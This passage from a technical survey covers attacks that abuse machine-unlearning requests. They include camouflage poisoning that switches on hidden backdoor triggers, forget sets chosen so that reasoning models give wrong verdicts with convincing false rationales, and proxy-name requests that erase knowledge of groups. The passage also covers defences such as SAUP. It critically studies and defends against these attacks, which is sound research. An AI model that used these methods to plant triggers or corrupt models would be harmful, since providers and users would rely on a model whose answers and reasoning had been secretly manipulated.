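| Training data | Genuine reviews | Poisoned reviews | Camouflage reviews | "Kettle" reviews labelled positive |
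|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 1,000 | 5 | 15 | 5 of 20 |
| After exact removal of the camouflage | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 5 |

Most of the evidence in the training data supports classifying a negative review that contains "kettle" as negative before the request, but all of it supports classifying the review as positive afterwards. This happens even if the provider carries out the request correctly, because exact unlearning removes only the forget set and keeps the five poisoned reviews. Retraining removes the backdoor only if the provider also finds and deletes those reviews, which the request doesn't list.

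Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, also planted a trigger that unlearning switches on, using similarly few samples. Their attack, BAU, took a single image and added five noisy copies with a wrong label and 10 or 15 copies with the correct label to training sets of roughly 35,000 to 60,000 images. The trained model never gave the wrong label to the original image or to 50 new noisy copies. After the model was retrained from scratch without the correctly labelled copies, it gave the wrong label every time, on all four datasets. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.34 points.

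In the simplest case the cancellation is exact. Di and colleagues consider a classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$, a score $f_\theta(x)$ and the linear loss $-y f_\theta(x)$. For every poisoned example $(x, y)$, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. Together the pair contributes

$$-y f_\theta(x) + y f_\theta(x) = 0$$

to the training loss, whatever the weights are. Training on the clean data, the poison and the camouflage therefore gives the same model as training on the clean data alone. Deleting the flipped copies restores the poison's full effect.

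A provider could easily spot identical images with opposite labels, and the cancellation is not exact for the losses that deep networks use. Di and colleagues therefore used gradient matching for both the poison and the camouflage. They matched the poison's gradient to that of the target image with the wrong label, as Geiping and colleagues had done, and the camouflage's gradient to that of the same image with its true label. The camouflage consisted of slightly altered, correctly labeled images from the target's class.

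The experiments used CIFAR-10, with about 300 poisoned and 300 camouflage images among 50,000, and the model was retrained from scratch to fulfil the unlearning request. Both stages succeeded in four of five trials on the most vulnerable network design and in one of five on the two most resistant. An attacker can test attempts on a private copy and submit only a version that works. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

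Defenders face the same problem when they clean a poisoned model. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that retraining after removing the known poisoned examples repaired only 41 per cent of the damage, because the undiscovered ones restored the trigger.

### From one image to a general trigger

Di and colleagues' attack targets one chosen image, so it has no trigger that works on other inputs. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also built a version of BAU with a true backdoor, triggered by a small white square in the corner of any image. The poison and camouflage images both carried the square, but only the poison was mislabelled. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.5 and 5 per cent before the request, and between 78 and 94 per cent after the provider retrained without any of the camouflage. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model or the other training data.

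When the attacker withdrew the camouflage in ten batches, the backdoor emerged late. The first five batches raised the attack success rate by an average of 10 points and the last five by 72. A provider that tests the model after each small request would see little change until most of the camouflage was gone.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that the attack needs more poisoned data to work against SISA, an exact unlearning method. SISA splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote, so a deletion requires retraining only the models trained on the affected shards. With nine shards, the attack on CIFAR-10 needed 1,500 poisoned images, compared with 300 for a single model. But accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 87 to 78 per cent. The researchers also propose ways to detect such requests.

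BAU's poisoned images carry wrong labels, which a person checking the data could notice. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) removes this weakness by keeping every image's correct label. Its attack trains one image generator to add a faint trigger to images of the target class and another to make camouflage from images of other classes. On CIFAR-10, the attack used about 500 poisoned and 1,500 camouflage images, and the request named only 250 of the camouflage images, or 0.5 per cent of the training set. Under SISA, the request raised the ASR from 9 to 89 per cent. The camouflage accounted for most of the backdoor's concealment before the request. In tests with gradient ascent instead of SISA, the ASR at that stage was 13 per cent with the camouflage generator and 62 per cent without it.

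In *UBA-Inf*, Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) start from an existing backdoor and design camouflage for it with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. Zhao and colleagues, who propose a competing attack, tested an adapted version of UBA-Inf that used only correct labels. On CIFAR-10, unlearning with SISA raised its success rate from 15 to 89 per cent. This made it as strong as their own attack, though it was more visible before unlearning.

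Other attacks require less knowledge of the model or target a different training setting. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker makes both poison and camouflage offline, without access to the provider's model. *BadFU* (2025) moves the attack to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without sharing their data. A malicious participant trains on poison and camouflage, then asks for the camouflage to be unlearned.

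### Requests that name only unaltered records

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) presents UNCLEAN, an attack designed so that a provider inspecting the forget set finds none of the faint alterations that might reveal camouflage. The attacker puts a nearly invisible trigger on some images of the target class and some images of other classes, all correctly labelled. The model then associates the trigger with several classes, which weakens its link to any one of them. Next, the attacker asks the provider to unlearn clean versions of the poisoned images from the other classes. Unlearning these damages the competing associations, but the link to the target class remains.

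They poisoned about 5 per cent of the training data and tried five approximate unlearning methods on four datasets. The attack success rate was 27 to 28 per cent before the request, so the backdoor was only partly hidden at the start. After the request it was 48 to 94 per cent, depending on the dataset and method. The classifiers were also weak on the harder datasets, with an accuracy of 71 per cent on the retained images from CIFAR-10 and 40 per cent on those from STL-10, a similar dataset with higher-resolution images. Zhao and colleagues object that a clean version of a poisoned image may never have been in the training set, in which case a provider that checks requests against its records would reject the request. With requests restricted to images that had been in training, the attack success rate still rose from 16 to 77 per cent under SISA.

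*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used unaltered records without camouflage. In its poisoned variant, the attacker puts a trigger on 0.5 to 1 per cent of the training images and later asks the provider to unlearn other images of their own, chosen to strengthen the trigger. When the attacker had poisoned 1 per cent of the images and controlled half of the training data, unlearning 3.9 per cent of the data raised the attack success rate from 37 to 86 per cent. Unlearning the same number of the attacker's images at random left the rate at 27 per cent, so the choice of images mattered. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91 to 79 per cent, which a provider would probably notice.

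Arazzi and colleagues report that UNCLEAN beats this variant, reaching 83 per cent compared with 45 for the older attack. The comparison is probably unfair. They say both attacks use 5 per cent poisoning, but their figures for the older attack on their main network match those that Liu, Wang and colleagues published for 0.5 per cent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a variant with no poisoned data. The attacker contributes only genuine images, then searches for a subset to withdraw and a faint trigger pattern that work well together. An attacker with 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 reached an ASR of 72 per cent by withdrawing 2.1 per cent of the training set, and one with half of CIFAR-10 reached 92 per cent by withdrawing 4.1 per cent. When other people's requests made up 60 per cent of the forget set, an attacker with 40 per cent of the data still reached an ASR of about 75 per cent. When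 the attacker worked from a substitute model, the ASR ranged from 22 to 65 per cent.

But it is unclear how much of this success comes from unlearning. A faint, carefully computed pattern can fool even an unmodified image classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues do not report how often their optimised pattern fooled the original model, and their baseline does not isolate the effect of the deletions because it randomises both the deletions and the pattern. Zhao and colleagues guard against this problem by requiring a clean model to classify triggered images correctly. Without such a check, the poison-free variant is weak evidence that a request alone can install a backdoor.

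The table compares the backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The experiments used different networks, triggers and amounts of poison, so small differences between rows mean little. "First-order" unlearning is gradient ascent (GA) on the forget set.

| Attack | What the request removes | Unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAU, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues | All 100 camouflage images, 0.2% of the data | Retraining from scratch | 0.5% | 78% |
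| Poisoned variant of Liu, Wang and colleagues | Unaltered images, 3.9% of the data | First-order | 37% | 86% |
| Variant of Liu, Wang and colleagues without poison | Unaltered images, 4.1% of the data | First-order | Not reported | 92% |
| UBA-Inf, re-run by Zhao and colleagues | Camouflage images | SISA | 15% | 89% |
| UBA-Inf, re-run by Zhao and colleagues | Camouflage images | First-order | 17% | 54% |
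| UNCLEAN, by Arazzi and colleagues | Unaltered images | First-order | 28% | 79% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 250 camouflage images, 0.5% of the data | SISA | 9% | 89% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 250 camouflage images, 0.5% of the data | First-order | 13% | 88% |

### How gradient ascent changes the attack

Exact retraining only uncovers what the poison taught. Gradient ascent can do more, because it pushes the weights away from the camouflage instead of merely leaving the camouflage out. Zhao and colleagues designed their camouflage with a loss that has this effect:

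$$1 + \frac{\langle g_c,\, g_T\rangle}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_T\|}.$$

$g_c$ is the gradient of a camouflage image with its true label, and $g_T$ is the gradient of a triggered image with the attacker's label. The loss is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that training on each camouflage image counteracts the trigger. Gradient ascent reverses this effect, so unlearning the camouflage images also directly trains the model to respond to the trigger.

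Zhao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 fits this account. After the unlearning request, their attack success rate was about one point lower with first-order unlearning than with SISA. For UBA-Inf, UNCLEAN and a third attack, it was between 35 and 42 points lower. Part of the gap may instead come from tuning, since Zhao and colleagues simulated unlearning while they trained their generators.

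Their result under SISA is harder to explain. After the request, the trigger worked 89 per cent of the time, even though about 1,250 of the 1,500 camouflage images remained in the training data. When they trained undivided models with fewer camouflage images from the start, the trigger worked only 22 per cent of the time with 1,000 images and 35 per cent with 250. The deleted images may have accounted for most of the suppression, because the generators were optimised for a later deletion. Until somebody reproduces the result, it is safer to assume that an attacker must withdraw most of the camouflage, as in BAU.

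### Whether the attack carries over to language models

All the success rates above come from image classifiers, so they do not show that a removal request can switch on a planted trigger in a generative language model. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) plants a trigger in language models, but does so during the unlearning run rather than in earlier training.

The argument about exact retraining applies to any model that learns from data. For text, the poison would be documents in which a trigger phrase precedes the attacker's chosen output, and the camouflage would be documents in which the same phrase precedes ordinary text. As with images, a provider that retrained without the camouflage would get a model trained on the poison. But few providers can afford to retrain a large model, so this version of the attack is mostly theoretical for pretraining data.

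Fine-tuning is a more realistic setting than pretraining. A company might fine-tune a language model on a few thousand customer conversations, then repeat the process without a customer's data whenever that customer withdraws it. Exact unlearning is practical at this scale, and one persistent customer could supply a noticeable share of the examples. In both respects, fine-tuning is much closer to the image experiments than pretraining is.

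In pretraining, the attacker would also have to keep the trigger hidden, which is harder than planting it. A small number of documents may be enough to teach a language model a trigger, but the attacker also needs a second set to cancel it, and the two must stay in balance. Di and colleagues measured how sensitive this balance is in image classifiers. With poison and camouflage each at 1 per cent of the data, the camouflage hid the poison in 80 per cent of the trials in which the poison worked. Halving the camouflage reduced this to 40 per cent, and raising the poison to 1.5 per cent reduced it to 20 per cent. These figures are rough because each setting had only six trials.

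Preparing a web-scale corpus could easily upset the balance between poison and camouflage. Developers remove near-duplicates and pages that look low in quality, and the attacker can't control which documents remain. If the filters remove too much camouflage, the trigger works immediately and the provider may find it. If they remove too much poison, the later request won't activate the trigger. Di and colleagues deleted random shares of both sets to simulate incomplete collection. The attack often still worked after losses of up to 30 per cent, but at 40 per cent the poison worked in only one of five trials. Filters that affect the two sets differently would be a harder test.

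Camouflage that cancels the poison at the end of pretraining may also stop working after later training. Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning and preference training, which change how a model responds to almost every prompt. The image experiments have no comparable stage, since the provider trains the classifier once and then unlearns.

The attack also depends on the unlearning method removing the camouflage's influence while leaving the poison's in place. Di and colleagues expect their attack to work against any approximate method with a proven guarantee, because such a method must produce nearly the same model as retraining. They report that it also worked against Amnesiac unlearning, an approximate method. The usual methods for language models have no such guarantee. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning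 Attacks* that several practical methods did not remove the effect of poisoned data from image classifiers or language models. This makes it harder for a provider to clean a poisoned model, but it may also protect a model from a camouflage attack, because a method that can't erase poison may not erase camouflage either.

Gradient ascent could still reveal a trigger without erasing anything. A language model assigns a score to every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. When a camouflage document has ordinary text after the trigger phrase, an ascent step lowers the score of the ordinary next word and raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability, if we ignore the effects of shared weights. If the poison has left the attacker's word as the second most likely, that word's score rises the most. The first steps of negative preference optimization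 (NPO) would have the same effect. If training has instead made the attacker's word very unlikely, the model is more likely to produce some other word or gibberish.

The attacker also needs the provider to unlearn the right documents. If a request gives only a name, the provider might put the poison in the forget set along with the camouflage. Camouflage attacks therefore depend on a service that lets contributors withdraw individual records, which is more likely where a company knows who supplied each training example.

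## Requests that flip answers or skew subjects they never name

Two studies from 2026 tested attacks on language models that, unlike camouflage attacks, need no poisoned training data. Chen and colleagues chose or edited training records so that unlearning them made a model misjudge particular film reviews and explain its wrong verdicts convincingly. Li and colleagues submitted an unlearning request containing only names, and the model lost knowledge of subjects the request did not mention. Neither attack uses a trigger, so ordinary questions produce the changed answers.

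### Wrong verdicts with a plausible rationale

Chen and colleagues attacked reasoning models, whose written steps let a user check the answer. Changing only the answer would leave a visible contradiction, so the attack aims to produce a wrong answer and a rationale that supports it.

The main test used SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A gradient search can't directly use the requirement that a rationale logically support its verdict, because that is a yes-or-no property and does not change smoothly with the weights. Chen and colleagues substituted a loss that does. In outline, if $x$ is a target review and $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are the word pieces of the false rationale and the wrong verdict, a loss of this type is

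$$L_T(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \,\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}).$$

When the loss is low, the model is likely to produce the whole false explanation and then the wrong verdict. The weights $w_t$ compensate for the length of the explanation. If all words had equal weight, a one-word verdict after a 100-word explanation would account for about 1 per cent of the terms, and many of the other terms would be words that appear in any explanation. Chen and colleagues give extra weight to the most influential words so that the search concentrates on them.

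The attacker then looks for a forget set $F$ that lowers this loss once the provider has unlearned it:

$$\min_F \; L_T\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\theta, F)\big).$$

Chen and colleagues use a formula for the updated weights instead of running unlearning in full for each candidate, and they guide the search with gradient matching.

They tested two settings. In the exact setting, the forget set contains unaltered training records and the attacker only chooses which ones to withdraw. In the altered-text setting, the attacker also changes the records within a fixed limit.

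The main test attacked Skywork-OR1-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, two open reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The provider ran gradient ascent (GA) on 1 to 5 per cent of the training data. Each of the 20 target inputs counted as a success if the verdict became wrong while the rationale still looked reasonable. The attack beat a random baseline in every trial and worked better with larger deletions. In one comparison at 5 per cent, the attack's text alterations had three times the attack success rate (ASR) of random alterations of the same size to the same records.

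In a published example, the original model classified a review correctly and gave a sound explanation. After unlearning, it called the same review positive, citing words such as "superior". Another attempt changed only the verdict. The rationale still followed the correct reasoning, so a careful reader would notice the mismatch.

### Few targets and a large deletion

With 20 targets, each one changes the measured success rate by five percentage points. If an attack flipped 10 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 27 to 73 per cent. Chen and colleagues also selected the targets in advance, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could flip a review picked for some other reason, such as the product it discusses.

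It is also unclear how narrow the change was. SST-2 has only two labels, so a model that drifted towards calling everything positive would flip every negative target. Chen and colleagues don't report forget quality or general utility, and readers can't tell a targeted flip from a general slant without the model's accuracy on other reviews. The random baseline shows that not every deletion of the same size has this effect, but the chosen text may do more damage of every kind, as the altered images of Huang and colleagues did. An ordinary accuracy test would expose a general slant but would probably miss 20 flipped reviews.

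A 5 per cent deletion is large for one requester. If a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, the attacker must request the deletion of 500 records, and must have contributed more than 500 to choose which ones to delete. Few requesters have contributed that large a share unless the fine-tuning set is small.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows neither the victim model's design nor its training data. The attacker prepared the request on a different model with a Twitter sentiment dataset, then used it against a model trained on SST-2. The transfer score was 0.85 from OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B to Skywork-OR1-7B and 0.94 in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues calculated each score by dividing the attack's success rate by the highest rate, so 0.94 means 94 per cent of the best result. The scores suggest that the choice of preparation model mattered little in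 these cases, but they do not measure how often the attack worked.

### Damaged reasoning and ordinary language models

Another version of the attack spoils the reasoning and leaves the final answer intact. Chen and colleagues tested it on OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B with STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples. They measured ROUGE-L recall, the share of a reference text's words that the output reproduces in the same order, and reported the relative loss after unlearning:

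$$\mathrm{PDR} = \frac{\mathrm{RL}_{\mathrm{before}} - \mathrm{RL}_{\mathrm{after}}}{\mathrm{RL}_{\mathrm{before}}}.$$

In one comparison, the reasoning lost 40 per cent of its initial score when the provider deleted 2 per cent of the data, and 70 per cent when it deleted 10 per cent. The final answers matched their references slightly better than before, so a provider that grades only final answers would see nothing wrong. However, the score compares wording, so a low score means that the reasoning changed, but not necessarily that it became false.

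Chen and colleagues tested the attack on two ordinary language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, using the fictitious biographies in TOFU. They had unaltered records unlearned with GA and representation misdirection (RMU). On Mistral with RMU, the targeted answers lost almost all of their initial score, compared with about 38 per cent after a random deletion, so the attack is not limited to GA. The models lost the ability to answer the targeted questions, but the researchers did not try to make them give answers chosen by the attacker.

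Chen and colleagues present their study as the first on reasoning models. It cannot be the first on language models in general, because Ren and colleagues released their common-word attack in May 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. *Forgetting to Forget* followed in October 2025 with an attack in which the party running the unlearning plants a backdoor. Chen and colleagues cite neither paper. Their contribution is a request designed to produce a particular wrong verdict with a matching rationale, whereas the attack by Ren and colleagues causes a general loss of ability.

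### Names that share internal representations

Providers could avoid altered text by not letting requesters supply the text to be forgotten. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) argues that outsiders' forget sets are hard to vet and proposes that requesters supply only a minimal "anchor", such as a name, though they would still choose which names to submit.

Li and colleagues exploit that choice in their Proxy Unlearning Attack. The attacker wants to damage what a model knows about a target, such as a company or a demographic group, that the provider would refuse to remove. So the attacker requests the removal of proxies, which are other entities that the provider is willing to remove and that the model represents in a similar way. The provider removes the proxies and checks that they are gone, but the removal also damages what the model knows about the target.

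The attack relies on superposition. A network with three neurons can give three features directions at right angles to one another. If it has to represent six features, some of the directions must overlap, and a change along one then affects the others. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this means for knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. They treat one weight matrix $W$ as a store that turns a key vector $k$, representing a subject, into a value vector $v$, representing what the model recalls about it. The usual edit makes the key $k_e$ produce a new value $v_e$. Its effect on any other key $k_j$ is

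$$W'k_j - Wk_j = p(k_e,k_j)\,\big(v_e - Wk_e\big), \qquad p(k_e,k_j) = \frac{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e},$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the keys. If $p$ is zero, the other subject stays as it was. If $p$ is 1, it receives the whole edit.

Hu and colleagues found that $p$ was close to zero for most pairs of subjects in every model they examined, but high for a few. In the first layer of four models, $p$ exceeded 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit to that layer that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's.

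Li and colleagues adapt this idea into a measure that they call Knowledge Superposition Detection (KSD). They insert each entity's name into a fixed set of questions, read the model's activations at the name, and average them over the questions. This gives one vector $h_e^{(l)}$ for entity $e$ at each layer $l$. Raw activations point in much the same direction for almost every entity, so comparing them directly would make everything look similar. A step called whitening removes the dominant shared variation, and KSD then takes the cosine of the angle between two entities:

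$$\tilde h_e^{(l)} = \big(C^{(l)}\big)^{-1/2} h_e^{(l)}, \qquad \rho^{(l)}(a,b) = \cos\!\big(\tilde h_a^{(l)}, \tilde h_b^{(l)}\big).$$

Two entities count as superposed if $\rho$ reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. The attacker ranks removable entities by their overlap with the target and discards those that overlap with nearly everything, because removing them would damage the model too broadly.

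The connection to gradients shows what such an attack can and cannot control. For one weight matrix and one position in the text, the gradient is the product of an incoming activation $h$ and an error signal $\delta$ from the layers above. The inner product of two gradients is therefore

$$\langle g_a, g_b\rangle = \langle \delta_a, \delta_b\rangle \,\langle h_a, h_b\rangle .$$

KSD roughly captures the activation factor. A large overlap means that the update can strongly affect the target, but which answers become more or less likely also depends on the error signals. Chen and colleagues search for forget data using a loss on the wrong answer they want, which accounts for both factors. The proxy attack has no term for the answer that should replace the correct one.

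### Results by subject and model family

Li and colleagues attacked LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Their targets came from CounterFact (general facts), UMLS (medical vocabulary) and SBIC (social media posts annotated for bias, which supplied terms for demographic groups). The attacker could draw its unlearning requests from up to 100,000 Wikidata entities. For each entity, the model had to explain what it is, its category and its associations. Another language model graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for factual correctness.

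Before any request, the targets' average score was between 0.83 and 0.93. The table gives the fall in average scores for an attacker with access to the weights, first under GA and then under negative preference optimization (NPO).

| Model | Subject | Targets, after removing proxies | Unrelated entities, after removing proxies | Targets, after removing random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | General facts | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
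| LLaMA | Medicine | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.07 |
| LLaMA | Demographic groups | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Qwen | General facts | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Qwen | Medicine | 0.24 / 0.36 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| Qwen | Demographic groups | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.06 |

Forgetting the proxies reduced the targets' scores by 0.33 on average, about six times as much as forgetting the same number of random names. This is good evidence that KSD can identify harmful names. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison controls for the number of names but not for how thoroughly the model forgot them. If the random names were harder to remove, part of the gap is due to a weaker update for those names.

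The smaller falls on Qwen do not show that its models are safer, because the unlearning itself worked poorly there. Scores for the requested names fell only from about 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.72 on Qwen, but from about 0.8 to between 0.29 and 0.52 on LLaMA.

In one setting, the damage extended to unrelated entities. After GA in the general-facts test on LLaMA, the model's own earlier answers about these entities had an average negative log-likelihood of 30.7 per word piece. Picking word pieces uniformly at random from LLaMA's vocabulary of about 128,000 would give 11.8, so the model now gave its former answers a lower probability than random guessing would. After NPO, the average was 3.3. Li and colleagues appear to have run both methods without a retain loss, since they trained on their retain examples only during the later repair. A retain loss might reduce the damage to unrelated entities,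 and perhaps to the targets as well. Li and colleagues did not test general ability.

The targets in the table are also unusually exposed, because the experiment kept only those with enough suitable proxies. An attacker can't count on finding proxies for a particular target. With 10,000 removable entities, KSD found proxies for 63 demographic targets and 273 medical targets. With 100,000, it found proxies for 86 demographic targets and 1,069 medical targets.

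On LLaMA, the average drop in demographic targets' scores grew from 0.12 with one requested name per target to 0.42 with sixteen. On Qwen it stayed between 0.12 and 0.13. The length of the unlearning run had a larger effect. In a subset of the demographic tests on LLaMA, one pass of GA lowered the targets' scores by 0.07 and the requested names' scores by 0.03, while eight passes lowered them by 0.86 and 0.80. A provider therefore can't protect the targets by stopping early, because a run short enough to leave their scores nearly unchanged also fails to remove the requested names.

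### Choosing proxies without the weights

An attacker who can only query a model has to use a substitute model to choose proxies. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B, using a smaller and a larger model from the same family to select the names. The table again lists the fall in the targets' scores, first under GA and then under NPO.

| Subject | Random names | Names chosen with the 3B model | Names chosen with the 14B model | Names chosen with the victim's weights |
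|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| Medicine | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.36 |
| Demographic groups | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.28 / 0.27 |

The average fall across the six tests was 0.06 with random names, 0.12 with the small substitute, 0.22 with the large one and 0.24 with the victim's own weights. A good substitute is therefore almost as useful as the weights themselves. The small substitute did barely better than chance in the medical test under NPO.

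No test crossed model families or used LLaMA as the victim. A provider whose models have no public relatives may be less exposed. But Hu and colleagues found that a few strongly overlapping pairs recurred in models with different designs and training data, which is some reason for caution. Two of their example pairs, the two Vladimirs and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1, are plainly related subjects, though, so a reviewer might spot such a connection.

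Li and colleagues say that proxies need not resemble their targets, but the evidence for this is mixed. The names shared few letter sequences, with an average overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the figure was 0.26 for general facts. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.66, but the researchers give no figure for random pairs, so it is hard to say whether that is high.

It is also unclear how much of the measured overlap reflects shared knowledge. For demographic targets and their proxies on LLaMA, the similarity was 0.9996 when the model read the names alone, but only 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for targets and unrelated entities in questions. The attack still works, but some of the overlap that KSD measures may come from how the model processes short names rather than from shared facts. The overlap may also shrink with scale, since Hu and colleagues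 found that it weakened as models within a family grew, in tests of up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody has published a test of the proxy attack on a model of the size that large providers sell.

### Wrong answers rather than biased ones

The published answers are mostly wrong or garbled and do not consistently favor or disfavor the target. After one attack, a model described a thriller film when asked about women, and a football team when asked which social group women belong to. It identified Australia as a science fiction film and Italian as a programming language. It produced only punctuation for the Hualapai, an indigenous people of Arizona, and repeated the word "known" for Nintendo.

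A grader that scores factual correctness cannot measure bias. An experiment to show bias would need to compare, for example, how favourably a model describes a group before and after the request, or how it treats otherwise identical people from different groups. Li and colleagues made neither comparison, so the social bias they say the attack can lead to is a possible consequence that they did not measure. Sentiment has shifted in a chosen direction when the person running the unlearning picked the target vector, but a requester who supplies names does not control that vector.

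Wrong answers can still harm people unequally. Scores fell most on the demographic tests, from 0.85 to 0.28 on LLaMA under GA, and a model that can no longer explain what a group is will answer questions about that group badly. Many of the answers were also fluent enough to mislead readers unfamiliar with the subject. In one case, the question described a spammer who wanted Nintendo presented as a medical technology provider. The original model refused to misrepresent the company, while the attacked model complied and cited a game accessory as support. This example came from a single run, so it does not show how often the attack removes refusals.

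Unlearning can cause similar failures without an attacker. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated questions about subjects closely and more distantly related to the removed material. Unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers in up to 98.7 per cent of test cases, although the original model could answer them. They designed their method to find such failures, so the figure does not measure how often users would encounter them.

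### Flagging the entities at risk

Li and colleagues propose a defence called Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP). It accepts every legitimate request and leaves the unlearning method unchanged, but adds a check before it runs and a repair afterwards.

The provider first compiles a list of protected entities. When a request arrives, the provider runs KSD between the requested names and this list, and flags for repair any protected entity that overlaps with a requested name. The check doesn't require guessing the requester's intentions, so it also covers accidents.

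In the experiments, the protected list was the entire dataset the targets came from, and the defence used the same measure as the attacker, so it was certain to flag every attacked target. The experiments therefore do not measure how often the defence would detect an attacker who chose proxies another way or picked names with an overlap just under the cut-off. They also do not measure how many flagged entities the update would have left undamaged.

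A real provider has to decide in advance which subjects to protect. It might list countries, religions, common diseases and large companies, but SAUP neither flags nor repairs any subject missing from the list. A longer list covers more subjects but also leads to more flags and repairs.

Whitening complicates the check because it uses the covariance of the entities being compared, so the same pair can get a different score when the list changes. If the list has fewer entities than an activation vector has dimensions (4,096 for LLaMA-3.1-8B), the covariance matrix has no inverse and the provider must adjust the calculation.

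Li and colleagues compared KSD with output testing, which questions the model about the protected entities after unlearning and flags an entity if its score has fallen by at least 0.3 and is now 0.5 or lower. On LLaMA after NPO, output testing left 25 to 35 per cent of the targets unflagged with one question per entity, depending on the subject, and 5 to 18 per cent with three. Some of the unflagged targets may have suffered little damage, so not all of them are necessarily missed detections. The two extra questions flagged most of the targets that the single question had not, which suggests that output testing is more useful than the headline comparison implies.

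### Repairing the damage

Teaching the flagged entities back to the model tends to revive the requested names as well, because the two share representations. SAUP therefore trains on four terms at once:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAUP}} = \lambda_V L_V + \lambda_R L_R - \lambda_U L_U + \lambda_{\mathrm{dec}} L_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

$L_V$ is the ordinary training loss on reference answers about the flagged entities, and $L_R$ is the same loss on unrelated ones. $L_U$ is the loss on the requested names. Its minus sign makes training perform gradient ascent on this loss, which keeps those names suppressed. The decoupling term $L_{\mathrm{dec}}$ penalises remaining overlap between a flagged entity and a requested name, both at the layers where KSD found the overlap and at neighbouring layers. This term changes only the requested name's representation.

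SAUP also removes part of the gradient that restores the flagged entities. If $g_V$ is that gradient and $g_U$ is the gradient that would restore the requested names, the update uses

$$g_V^{\perp U} = g_V - \max\!\left(0, \frac{\langle g_V, g_U\rangle}{\|g_U\|^2}\right) g_U .$$

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the maximum is zero and $g_V$ does not change. Otherwise, the formula subtracts the part of $g_V$ that would also bring back the requested names.

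The table averages the scores over the three subjects and both unlearning methods.

| Model | Entities | Before the request | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Targets | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA | Requested names | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Qwen | Targets | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | Requested names | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The repair restored most of the targets' scores but, on LLaMA, also undid part of the removal. The best result was in the demographic tests with GA, where the targets regained 88 per cent of what they had lost and the names whose removal was requested regained 19 per cent. In the general-facts test with NPO, the figures were 71 and 54 per cent. Someone with a valid claim to erasure might not accept a model that has recovered more than half of what the provider removed.

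A simpler repair acts on the entities flagged by output testing but omits the decoupling term and the gradient projection. It brought back more of the requested names than SAUP did in all three subjects. In the demographic tests with NPO, the requested names scored 0.63 after the simpler repair and 0.46 after SAUP, and the simpler repair restored the targets less well. In the other two subjects, it restored the targets slightly better than SAUP did. In a separate test that removed SAUP's terms one at a time, the requested names' score rose from 0.37 to 0.53 without the suppression term and to 0.45 without decoupling, so both terms help.

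It is less certain that the repair restores the original knowledge. After the repair, LLaMA's negative log-likelihood on its old answers about demographic targets was only 0.04 to 0.05 per word piece, or a typical probability of about 95 per cent or more for each piece, so the model may have memorised those answers almost word for word. It also answered reworded questions correctly in the published examples, but these cover only a handful of entities. A provider that uses SAUP should test the repaired entities with questions that were not part of the repair, and then check the requested names again.

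## Triggers and biases planted by whoever runs the unlearning

A contractor hired by a company to unlearn customer data, or a distributor who publishes a "cleaned" copy of an open model, controls both the loss functions and the data. Either could train the model towards a hidden behaviour and call the work unlearning. A requester has no say in how the provider runs the unlearning, so a successful attack by a contractor or distributor does not show what a requester could achieve alone.

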